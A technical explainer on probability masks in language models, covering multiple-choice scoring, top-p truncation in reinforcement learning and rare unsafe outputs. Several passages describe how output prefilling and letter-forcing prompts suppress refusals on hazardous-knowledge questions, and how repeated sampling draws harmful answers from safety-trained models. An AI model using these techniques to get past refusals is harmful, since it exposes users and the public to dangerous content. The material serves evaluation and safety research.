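The position of the low value helps narrow down its cause. At a brace or quotation mark, it concerns the format. Inside the answer, it may mean that the model would otherwise write something the rules exclude, as in the `matrix_rank` case. The code there began with a comment naming PyTorch 2.0.0, so the model had the relevant instruction but still gave a higher probability to a function that this version lacks. That looks like outdated or poorly applied knowledge of the library.

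Repeating a few measurements at the same point in the output can separate the causes. The researcher can first list the most probable blocked tokens and sum the probabilities of all tokens that spell permitted text, including `{"` as well as `{`. The researcher can then state the schema in the prompt, explicitly tell the model to start with the brace, and measure again. If their total probability is still low, adding a worked example can show whether the wording was the problem. Finally, the researcher can put a finished answer in the prompt and, separately, score the model's unconstrained answers to the same questions.

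| Likely cause | Most probable blocked tokens | After stating the schema | With a finished answer in the prompt | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred format | "Ok", "The", a code fence | Mass rises | Mass may rise further | Often correct |
| Misunderstood instruction | The start of a different format | Mass stays low until an example makes the format clear | Mass stays low without the example | Often correct |
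| Tokenisation | Tokens that contain the permitted characters | Little change | Little change | Often correct |
| Inability to answer | Words or working where the value should go | Mass rises at the braces, but not in the answer | Mass rises in the answer | Often wrong |

These are predictions, and real cases can combine several rows. For instance, a model that needs to reason before answering would give correct free answers but still put words where the value should go. Supplying a finished answer would raise the permitted mass both for this model and for one that can't solve the problem, so only their free answers distinguish them.

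Measurements should start at the first token. After a mask has forced several improbable tokens, the model is continuing text unlike most of what it would write or saw in training, so low probability on valid tokens may result from the earlier forcing. If stating the schema raises the probability of an opening brace from 0.01 to 0.95, the original value reasonably predicted how the model would begin without the instruction, but it was not good evidence that the model couldn't produce JSON.

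## Multiple-choice questions and the probability outside the listed answers

Many tests of a language model's knowledge, opinions or character score its next-token probabilities instead of a written reply. The prompt lists options under the letters A to D, and the evaluator masks every next token except those four letters and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. This removes the probability of refusals, hedges such as "It depends", and openings such as "The answer is", which could lead to any of the options.

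Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.03, B 0.01, and C and D almost nothing. The other 0.96 goes to "I", the start of "I can't help with that". Rescaling the probabilities of the four options to sum to 1 gives A 0.03/0.04, or 75%. The model appears to favour A, although it would choose A in 3% of its replies and refuse in 96%.

Now suppose the 0.96 goes to "The", the start of "The correct answer is", after which the model writes B nine times out of ten and A otherwise. It would answer A about 13% of the time and B about 87%, but the rescaled score for A is still 75%. If $p_a$ is the probability of letter $a$ and $u$ is the mass outside the options, then

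$$p_a \le P(\text{the reply chooses } a) \le p_a + u$$

provided that a reply starting with a letter really chooses it. In this example, the first token tells us only that the model would choose A between 3% and 99% of the time.

### Competition between wordings

Some tests score the full text of each option instead of its letter. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The best option is "whirlpool bath", but a model is more likely to write "bathtub", which is not listed. The probability it gives to "bathtub" can't also go to "whirlpool bath", so a worse option such as "puddle" may get the highest score.

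Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short, neutral lead-in:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{lead-in})}$$

With this score, a rare phrase can rank first if the question makes it much more likely than usual. The score was the best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of 16 test sets, depending on the size of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 model. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA but fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another science test.

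To test whether competition caused the low scores, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect. The original test compares "it was crowded" with "it was 3 AM" as endings to "The bar closed because". The reversed test uses each reason as the prompt and scores the same sentence about the bar closing. Averaged over their eight models, plain probability scored 71.9% on the original test and 72.7% on the reversed one, while the corrected score reached 74.8% on the original. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition was the main problem, but removing it produced only about a quarter of the gain from the correction. The reversed sentences were also less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

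Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition from other wordings cannot change the top answer if the probability mass outside the options is smaller than the gap between the two best options. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 can't close the gap of 0.20. In the refusal example, the gap is 0.02 and the outside mass is 0.96, so other wordings could change the top answer.

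They then varied the prompts given to six models. When the prompt included lettered options and one worked example, the probability mass on the options rose to nearly 100% in every model, but accuracy did not always rise. Across prompts on MMLU, exam questions from 57 subjects, the rank correlation between mass and accuracy was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, both trained to follow instructions. It was −0.84 for curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict text.

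On MMLU, listing the options without the question raised the total probability on them from zero to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that probability by only 3 percentage points, but it raised accuracy by 12. A high probability on the options therefore mostly shows that the model is drawing on the list.

### First tokens against written answers

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared a model's most probable letter with the answer it then wrote. They gave six chat models 414 opinion-survey questions, asking each with its options in ten different orders, and also tested the models on MMLU. A classifier sorted the survey replies into the listed options and refusals with 99% accuracy.

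On the survey questions, the letter and the written answer disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Chance doesn't explain this mismatch, because the models always wrote their most probable token. Some disagreement is unavoidable when replies are sampled at random, as *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) shows formally.

The table gives results for five of the models when prompted to answer with a single letter. Entropy measures how much the answers varied when the options changed order, and is zero if the answer never changed.

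| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: letter and written answer differ | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.2% | 10.2% | 9.0% |
| MMLU accuracy: letters | 34.9% | 40.2% | 53.9% | 53.2% | 65.9% |
| MMLU accuracy: written answers | 41.0% | 47.6% | 55.6% | 53.6% | 66.3% |
| Survey entropy: letters | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Survey entropy: written answers | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

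The top letter also depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included a sample question ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B ranked C first about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

Refusals partly explain why the written answers of the smaller Llama 2 models look very stable. Llama 2 7B refused up to 51.4% of the survey questions, and a model that refuses every time has an entropy of zero. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu et al., 2024) reports an extreme case in which Llama 2 7B refused all 895 MMLU questions about moral scenarios. Its written answers therefore showed no bias toward any option, while its first-token probabilities still produced an accuracy score.

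In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) checked how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was one of the answer letters. They also tested starting the model's reply with a fixed prefix, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The results below are for SciQ, a set of science questions.

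| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Phi-4-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token is a listed letter | 2.4% | 95.7% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Accuracy, comparing letters only | 97.1% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| Top token is a listed letter, with prefix | 100% | 99.9% | 73.1% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy, comparing letters only, with prefix | 98.3% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.3% |

Llama-3.1-8B would almost never have started its reply with an answer letter, but among the letters, it ranked the correct one first 97% of the time. This is strong evidence that it could identify the correct answers. The ranking probably remains from earlier training on exam-like text. Later training on conversational replies teaches the model to start with other words, but once all the letters have low probabilities, each update barely changes their logits.

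However, the ranking isn't always good. Gemma-2-9B scored 31.8% on the same questions without the prefix and 98.3% with it. Someone relying on its letters alone would have concluded that it knew very little science.

The prefix also prevents a subtler mistake, which is to count the token "A" as the model's choice when it starts a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C". But Cappelletti and colleagues borrowed the technique from attacks that get models to answer questions they would otherwise refuse. Results with a prefix therefore can't show whether a model would have answered without it.

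Even an almost certain first token may reveal little about the answer. On school mathematics problems, the chat version of Gemma4-31B puts nearly all its probability on one opening token. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced the model to start with other tokens from its top 20, and it still solved the problems about as often. The high probability therefore reflected how the model usually starts its replies.

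### Surveys of opinion and character

Opinion questions have no correct answer, so accuracy can't show whether the letters a model picks mean anything. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answers stayed the same when the options were reversed or their text was replaced with letters. Ten models simulated respondents to four political surveys and produced 32 million answers by eight methods. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement across these changes was as follows, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

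| How the answer was obtained | Agreement |
|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.27 |
| First token after "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| First token, vocabulary restricted to the options | 0.53 |
| An option inside enforced JSON | 0.74 |
| Free text, which the model then classified | 0.76 |

The JSON method also forces the model to choose a listed option, so a forced answer can be stable. The fixed prefix that helped so much on knowledge questions made little difference here. But these models were predicting other people's answers, so the results concern the methods more than the models' own opinions.

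In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) examined the models' own positions using 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, translated into seven more languages. They compared the models' rescaled probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 with the ratings that GPT-4.1 gave the models' written paragraphs on the same scale. The two distributions were close for Qwen 2.5 72B but far apart for Llama 3.3 70B in every language.

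On 20 of the scenarios, they also compared the models with four people. No model differed significantly from the people when it gave a number, but nine of the eleven models did when they wrote paragraphs, mostly by endorsing restrictions more often. Some of the difference between formats may come from how the paragraphs were rated, since two human annotators gave exactly the same rating only 56% of the time.

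*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) compared token probabilities, the probability of whole answers, and generated text. According to a summary by Samway and colleagues, small changes to the prompt affected all three, and the measured values correlated only weakly with what models did in scenarios involving those values.

Questionnaires have the same problem even when their results are highly reliable. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave 25 models 300 questions about typical chatbot behaviour, 30 times each. The answers formed five consistent traits, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' open-ended replies was 0.09. Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40.

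Broad questions could explain such a gap, but more specific ones may not close it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that general personality inventories have limited power to predict behaviour, and treats specific questions, asked in the same session as the task, as the best case for self-reports. But *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) closely matched its scenarios to the questionnaire statements and still found that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. An answer to "Do you add unnecessary warnings?" is therefore weak evidence of how often a model adds them, even if the answer never changes.

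### When the instruction removes the refusal

In the opening example, the refusal still had a probability of 0.96, so anyone who looked outside the four letters would have found it. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) show in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that a test's wording can remove the refusal from the distribution altogether. They used WMDP, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

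They selected 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly by letter but refused in at least six of ten attempts when it had to answer freely. Given just the question and options, the model put a probability of about 0.5 on "I", the usual first word of its refusals. A sentence introducing the question as multiple choice left that probability at 0.34 to 0.52. An instruction to reply with only a letter lowered it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

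Measuring the probability outside the options under that instruction would not have revealed the problem, because the model would seem willing to answer questions it usually refuses in ordinary use. The correct letters are good evidence that the model has the knowledge, but they don't show that it would share it with a user who asked.

Epifantsev and colleagues attribute the effect to attention heads that select the letter and so suppress the refusal. Disabling ten of these heads lowered the correct letter's probability from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised the refusal token's from about 0.008 to 0.05. The refusal token's probability was 0.5 without the letter instruction, so these heads explain only a small part of the effect. Disabling such heads in Qwen3-8B, the other model they tested, did not bring the refusals back.

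A forced choice hides more refusals on some tasks than on others. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Llama3-8B refused 55% of requests to judge whether text was offensive when the prompt did not force an answer. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which tested more recent models on political writing tasks, only 0.9% of 146,350 outputs were refusals, and the rate ranged from 0.1% for Mistral to 2.9% for DeepSeek.

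### Figures to report beside a forced answer

The letter probabilities predict which option a model would choose if its response to that particular prompt had to start with a letter. They are also good evidence of knowledge if accuracy is well above chance and stays there when the options are reordered. An evaluator who treats them as evidence of an opinion or a willingness to answer must also show that the model makes the same choice when it is free to write something else.

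Evaluators should first report the total probability outside the listed options, before rescaling, along with the most probable tokens there. The opening example would then read "A 3%, B 1%, refusal 96%". If most of the outside probability is on "The" instead, the evaluator needs to let the model finish the sentence.

An evaluation should compare a model's letter choices with its free-text answers to prompts that omit the letter instruction, and it should count refusals and hedges as separate outcomes. If a model refuses half the questions and agrees with its letter choice on 90% of the rest, its overall agreement is 45%. A model that answers every question but contradicts its letter choice on 55% of them would have the same overall agreement.

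To measure stability, the evaluator can shuffle the options and report how often the model chooses the same content. A model that always chooses the letter A will choose each of four options a quarter of the time across all possible orders. Here too, the evaluator needs to count refusals separately, because they can make the answers look stable even when the model has chosen none of the options.

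These checks are still needed when the list includes "Refuse" and "I don't know". When Wang and colleagues added those two options and "No correct answer" in *Look at the Text*, the most probable letter stood for a different answer than before in up to nearly 70% of questions, while the written answers changed much less in most of the models.

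## Truncated sampling in reinforcement learning of language models

Many developers cut off part of a model's distribution during reinforcement learning, much as an evaluator does after training by comparing only the answer letters. They often use top-p truncation to keep very improbable tokens out of the rollouts. At each position, the sampler keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$, called the nucleus, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

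The nucleus works as an action mask that changes as the model learns, because the model's own probabilities determine it. It excludes at most $1-p$ of the probability at any position, far less than the masks in µRTS did. Training can still go badly wrong if the update uses probabilities over the full vocabulary rather than over the nucleus.

### Where the importance ratio goes wrong

Rollouts usually come from a slightly older copy of the model than the one the trainer is updating. Importance sampling corrects for the difference by giving each sampled token a weight:

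$$r(a) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the current policy and $\mu$ is the distribution the sampler drew from. A token that the current policy would choose twice as often as the sampler did counts double. For any function $f$ of the token, the weighted average over the sampler's draws is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\big[r(a) f(a)\big] = \sum_{a:\, \mu(a) > 0} \pi_\theta(a) f(a)$$

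The weighted sum equals the average under the current policy if the sampler can draw every token to which that policy gives any probability. Truncation violates this condition because the sampler never draws tokens outside the nucleus. The sum therefore omits them, and reweighting the other tokens cannot correct for this. Yang, Shi and colleagues call this problem support mismatch in *Stale but Stable* (2026).

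Suppose tokens A and B each have probability 0.45 and the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.10. With $p = 0.9$, the nucleus contains only A and B, and the sampler draws each with probability 0.50. If the trainer then computes A's probability over the full vocabulary, A's ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 before any update. In general, every ratio starts at the permitted mass, as with off-policy masking in µRTS.

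This error distorts PPO's clipping. With the common limits of 0.8 and 1.2, the probability of A could rise from 0.45 to 0.60 before clipping stopped it if A were rewarded, but could fall only to 0.40 if A were penalised. Without truncation, the limits would be 0.54 and 0.36. The error also compounds over a sequence. After 100 such tokens, the product of the ratios is about 0.00003 rather than 1, even though the two copies of the model are identical.

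Truncation can also make the mismatch look smaller than it is. Yang and colleagues show that half the average of $|r - 1|$ equals the total variation distance between sampler and trainer, provided the sampler can produce every token. In the example this formula gives 0.05, but the true distance is 0.10, because the average covers only sampled tokens and leaves out the trainer's probability on the tokens that truncation removed.

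The ratio also moves away from one because the program that generates rollouts and the one that computes updates use different numerical routines, so they can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) describes this error as a shift in the token's log-odds whose typical size is about the same for likely and unlikely tokens. A shift of 0.1 changes a probability of 0.99 by a factor of 1.001, 0.5 by a factor of 1.05, and 0.01 by a factor of 1.10. Rare tokens therefore have the noisiest ratios, which is one reason to keep them out of rollouts.

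### Replaying the sampler's mask

The most direct remedy gives the trainer the same mask as the sampler. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls this "Keep Sampling Mask". It works as follows:

1. At each position, the sampler records which tokens were in the nucleus.
2. The system stores these sets along with the rollout.
3. The trainer masks all tokens outside the stored set before its own softmax.
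4. It uses the resulting probabilities in the ratio.

In the example, A's probability is now 0.50 in both programs, so its ratio starts at 1. The trainer can't recompute the nucleus from the current policy, because even a small change in the policy could exclude a borderline token that the sampler drew, giving it probability zero.

Microsoft AI (2026) used the method with $p = 0.97$ to train its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, and found that letting gradients through the logits outside the nucleus could make training diverge "within a few training steps". Replaying the mask substantially reduced the divergence between the sampler's and trainer's policies.

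Distorted clipping is unlikely to explain a failure that fast. At $p = 0.97$ every ratio starts between 0.97 and 1, and Microsoft AI's clipping limits are wide, with a lower limit of 0.4. A more likely cause is that a full-vocabulary update adjusts the excluded logits after every sampled token, and PPO's clipping doesn't directly limit those changes. The same is true of naive masking in µRTS, which didn't make the agents diverge, so this can be only part of the explanation. Microsoft AI's system also ran up to 40 gradient steps ahead of the model that generated the rollouts, so small errors had time to build up.

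Replaying the masks requires extra storage and data transfer. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a mask with one bit per token takes 12.5 kilobytes per position, or 1.6 gigabytes for a rollout of 128,000 tokens, the longest that Microsoft AI used. Listing only the permitted tokens takes far less space when the nucleus is small. Microsoft AI reports that larger values of $p$ improve exploration but increase the overhead of transferring the masks. It chose 0.97 as a compromise.

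*DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that top-p sampling with a replayed mask kept the model's language consistent during training. Training also rewarded language consistency directly on reasoning and agent tasks, so the mask may explain only part of this consistency. Microsoft AI also rewarded writing in English and found top-p sampling "similarly effective" at preventing single, improbable foreign words. Neither company gives figures for these effects in its account of the method. An ablation would train the same model with no truncation, with truncation alone, and with truncation and replay.

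### Sampling from the full vocabulary

The other remedy is to stop truncating. Yang and colleagues did this when they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. Their sampler could draw any token, which satisfies the support condition without storing masks. The KL divergence between trainer and sampler stayed around 0.001. They don't report a run with truncation for comparison, so we can't tell from this low value which remedy works better.

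Full coverage alone didn't make training stable. When the sampler's weights were up to eight training steps old, two standard algorithms collapsed late in training. In one run, the score on a mathematics benchmark peaked near 0.34, then fell to about 0.14. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to stale rollouts and differences between the two programs. Their remedy tightens PPO's clipping for the tokens with the largest mismatch.

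Even when the sampler can produce every token, its probabilities may differ from the trainer's. The paper gives the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax, as 0.95 in its main text and 1.0 in an appendix. A temperature of 0.95 leaves every token possible but changes the probabilities, so the trainer would have to apply it too.

The main drawback of sampling from the full vocabulary is that rare tokens turn up. If unwanted foreign-language tokens had a total probability of 0.00001 at each position, a rollout of 128,000 tokens would contain at least one 72% of the time. GRPO, a common algorithm for this kind of training, samples several responses to each prompt and gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on how the response's reward compares with the group's average. If a response contains a stray word and still reaches the right answer,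 the update reinforces the stray word too.

The clipping rule determines how far the word's probability can then rise. PPO with a ratio limit of 1.2 would stop raising the probability of a token that started at 0.00001 once it reached 0.000012. DPPO, an alternative that Yang and colleagues also tested, limits the change in probability instead of the ratio. With their threshold of 0.001, the same token's probability could rise about a hundredfold, to about 0.001, before the limit took effect.

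### NLPO and masks written in the prompt

An earlier method used truncation deliberately to aid training. Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, suspected that reinforcement learning was unstable for language models because they choose among so many tokens, about 50,000 in GPT-2. Their method, NLPO, was partly modeled on Huang and Ontañón's work on invalid actions. It keeps a second copy of the policy, updates it periodically, and masks out tokens outside the copy's top-p nucleus during sampling.

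NLPO allows only tokens in the nucleus of a recent version of the policy, so a token that the current policy has just made probable may be unavailable until that version is next refreshed. Ramamurthy and colleagues describe this as learning to mask less relevant tokens, but the mask has no training objective of its own.

The published algorithm samples with the mask but computes the ratio without it, dividing the new policy's unmasked probability by the old policy's. In the example, that gives 0.45/0.45 = 1. The denominator is not the probability with which the sampler drew the token, even though the ratio looks correct. Naive masking in µRTS works the same way.

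The table compares the options for the same example, with an added token C that is outside the nucleus and has probability 0.02. It assumes that NLPO has just refreshed its mask. The gradient shown is for C's logit after the model samples A with an advantage of 1.

| | Truncation, full-vocabulary update | NLPO | Replayed mask | No truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler's probability for A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
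| A's ratio before learning | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for C's logit | −0.018 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Can the sampler draw C? | No | No | No | Yes |

Ramamurthy and colleagues report that NLPO was more stable than PPO and performed better in both automatic and human evaluations. They also found that NLPO with a penalty for moving away from the original language model balanced reward and natural-sounding text better than PPO did. These results support restricting the sampler, but the experiments don't test whether the ratio should include the mask.

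*VAM* (Verbalized Action Masking) avoids the mismatch by putting the mask in the prompt. The prompt lists the chess moves the model may choose, and the model samples its answer with no mask on its logits. Unlisted answers receive a fixed penalty. The sampler and trainer both use the model's ordinary probabilities for that prompt, so the ratio of their probabilities starts at 1, and training acts directly on the probabilities of unlisted moves.

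The list also forces the model to explore. If every response in a group picks the same move, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. *VAM* therefore checks whether the group included the best available move, according to a chess engine. If it didn't, the next prompt leaves out the valid moves the model has already tried, and the model samples another group. This continues until the model finds the best move or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

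The method learned more efficiently than strong baselines and ended with better results. The tests were chess puzzles outside the training data and full games, scored by how much each move lowered the engine's evaluation of the player's position.

After the first round, the moves missing from the list are legal, and some may be nearly as good as the best one. A model that chooses one of them has failed to follow the list, but this doesn't show that it has learned chess poorly. Low probability on the missing moves means the model has learned to follow the list, not necessarily that it rates those moves as bad.

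### Masks that drop whole responses

The word "mask" has another meaning in this literature. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes two common ways to correct for unreliable samples: capping the importance ratios of individual tokens and rejecting whole responses. The first is often called "truncated importance sampling", although it truncates these ratios and not the vocabulary.

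*DeepSeek-V3.2* replays the sampling mask and also drops some responses from the loss. It drops a response when its reward was below the group's average and the current policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved too far from the sampler $\mu$, as measured by the average of $\log(\mu/\pi_\theta)$ over the response's tokens.

Averages of this kind can hide large changes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARM* that if one token's ratio is 10 and another's is 0.1, their logarithms cancel. CARM instead averages the absolute values of the logarithms. On four mathematics benchmarks, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model averaged 64.1% without a response mask, 67.3% with a mask based on ordinary averages, and 70.4% with CARM.

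A response mask blocks the gradient for every logit in the dropped response, much as excluding replies to check from the loss did for the chess models. It keeps all tokens in the softmax, so a full-vocabulary trainer still adjusts every logit in the remaining responses. A sampling mask keeps every response in the loss and blocks the gradient only for tokens outside the nucleus at each position.

The two kinds of mask can interfere with each other if the trainer doesn't replay the nucleus. If the permitted mass were 0.9 at every position, each response would have a CARM score of 1.11 before any learning. A mask with the threshold of 1.02 that Zhang and colleagues used in one comparison would then reject every response.

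### What happens to the excluded tokens

With a replayed mask, the logits outside the nucleus get no direct gradient, like those of masked actions in µRTS. But in a language model, these logits don't start at random initial values, because pretraining adjusted them at every position. A token outside the nucleus at one position is often inside it at another, where training updates the token's output weights. As in µRTS, training on the permitted tokens also changes the shared features.

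The total probability of the excluded tokens, or the tail, can change even if their logits don't. As in µRTS, it falls when the policy's preference among the permitted tokens sharpens. If training raises A's probability under the mask from 0.5 to 0.9, A's unnormalised weight rises from 0.45 to 1.35 and B's falls from 0.45 to 0.15, so the tail's probability drops from 0.10 to 0.10/(1.35 + 0.15 + 0.10), or about 0.06.

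Training can also bring an excluded token into the nucleus. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, and $p$ is 0.9. The nucleus is the first two tokens. If training makes those two equally likely, their combined probability falls to 0.88 and the third token's rises to 0.07. The next nucleus then includes the third token, so the sampler can draw it and training can correct it.

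This limits how much total probability the tail can gain. Once the excluded tokens hold more than $1-p$ at some position, the next rollout that reaches that position can sample the most probable of them, whereas an invalid action in µRTS could gain any amount of probability without ever becoming available. The limit doesn't apply in contexts that rollouts never reach. It also doesn't constrain which tokens make up the remaining few percent, which can matter a great deal if some of them begin harmful answers.

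Replay also stops direct training at positions where the model is confident. At $p = 0.97$, a token with a probability of 0.97 or more is the only token in the nucleus. Its masked probability is 1 whatever its logit is, so its gradient is zero whether the response scored well or badly. Without truncation, a bad score would still lower the token's logit slightly and raise the others.

Any other change in the tail must come through shared weights or additional loss terms. Microsoft AI used no weight decay in this stage of training, which rules out one source of drift in the excluded logits. DeepSeek uses a penalty for moving away from a reference model, but such a penalty would act directly on the excluded logits only if the trainer computed it from unmasked probabilities.

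*DeepSeek-V3.2* and Microsoft AI describe their masks but don't report how much probability the excluded tokens keep or how that probability changes during training. Yang and colleagues report the mismatch between sampler and trainer, which is a different quantity, and note that their method doesn't constrain tokens the sampler didn't draw.

According to *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026), the programs that generate rollouts usually return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which is a practical obstacle to measuring how much probability the policy gives to permitted tokens. The trainer, however, computes logits for the whole vocabulary before applying the mask, so it could record this total at each position with little extra work.

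The ratio between the probabilities of two tokens outside the nucleus is a better measure of drift than the permitted mass. Sharpening among the permitted tokens also changes the permitted mass, so the mass alone wouldn't reveal drift. The ratio depends only on the two tokens' logits, so this sharpening leaves it unchanged. Measuring many such pairs on a fixed set of texts, before and after training, would show how much the shared weights had rearranged the tail.

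Users also rarely see tokens from the tail. NVIDIA lists a top-p of 0.95 among its recommended settings for running DeepSeek-V3.2 locally, and Microsoft AI tested its model at 0.97, the same value as in training. Someone who turned truncation off could draw up to 30 excluded tokens in every 1,000 at positions like those in the rollouts. If one of those tokens had a probability of 0.0001, it would appear about once in every 10,000 draws at such positions. That low probability would not be evidence that reinforcement learning had discouraged the token, since the model may have given it much the same probability before that training began.

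## Rare unsafe answers and facts a model was trained to withhold

Developers also try to rule out whole answers, such as instructions for a crime or a private fact the model learned from its training data. Training can make these forbidden answers rare, but a system that samples from the model often enough will eventually produce some.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes alignment training as pushing undesirable responses into the tails of the output distribution, where they rarely appear in tests but do appear under heavy use. The probability of a forbidden answer is also harder to measure than that of an illegal chess move, because it is a sum over a huge number of possible texts. Developers can't read it directly from the logits, so they have to estimate it from what a filter blocks or by sampling.

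### What a block rate measures

An output filter does not change the model's distribution, so if an operator switched the filter off, users would see every forbidden answer the model gives.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. A low-compute classifier based on the model's internal activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which uses more compute and decides whether to block them. The filter checks the answer in batches as the model writes it, together with the user's request. On real traffic it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, versus 0.38% for an earlier system.

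Cunningham and colleagues present this drop as an improvement in the filter, with fewer false alarms. It is not evidence that Claude had become safer. Because the filter also considers the request, a block may depend as much on what the user asked as on what the model wrote.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the standard relation between the rate a fallible judge reports and the true rate. Let $D$ be the share of answers that are really forbidden, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of acceptable answers that it blocks by mistake. The block rate $b$ is then

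$$b = rD + f(1-D), \qquad \text{so} \qquad D = \frac{b-f}{r-f}$$

Suppose a filter catches 90% of forbidden answers and wrongly blocks a fraction $f$ = 0.05% of acceptable ones. If one answer in 100,000 is forbidden, the block rate is 0.0509%, and 98% of the blocks are mistakes. If forbidden answers become ten times as common, the block rate rises only to 0.059%. The formula can correct for the mistakes, but only with a very accurate value of $f$. An operator who used 0.049% instead of 0.05% would estimate the rate of forbidden answers at about twice its true value.

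*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same bias in content moderation. Measured rates are too high when violations are rare and too low when they are common. For the filter in the example, the measured rate goes from too high to too low as the true rate rises past about 0.5%.

A filter that misses most forbidden answers can make a system look much safer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language-model judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in agents that handle transactions, and flagged nothing in one part of the tests. A block rate of zero from such a judge doesn't put an upper limit on the true rate of forbidden answers unless people also label some of the answers independently.

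### How exposure grows with use

At one forbidden answer per 100,000 queries, a million queries give ten on average. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.99995$$

A filter that catches 90% of them lets one through on average, and the chance that at least one gets through is still 63%.

The chance of at least one harmful answer is close to the average number of harmful answers only when that average is far below 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. This gives an average of one harmful answer a day, and a footnote in the paper treats the chance of at least one as equal to this average. The chance on any given day is actually 63%, because some days have several harmful answers and others have none.

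At a rate of one in 100,000, an ordinary safety test of 1,000 answers would find no forbidden answers 99% of the time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses a standard confidence bound for such results. If none of $n$ independent samples is forbidden, the rate is below $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$, with 95% confidence. A thousand clean answers therefore show only that the rate is below 0.3%, or 3,000 forbidden answers per million queries. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean samples.

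### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues measured the risk separately for each request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly worded harmful requests and collected one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled answers for each. A small language model trained as a judge then graded how much each answer would help someone carry out the request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
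|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

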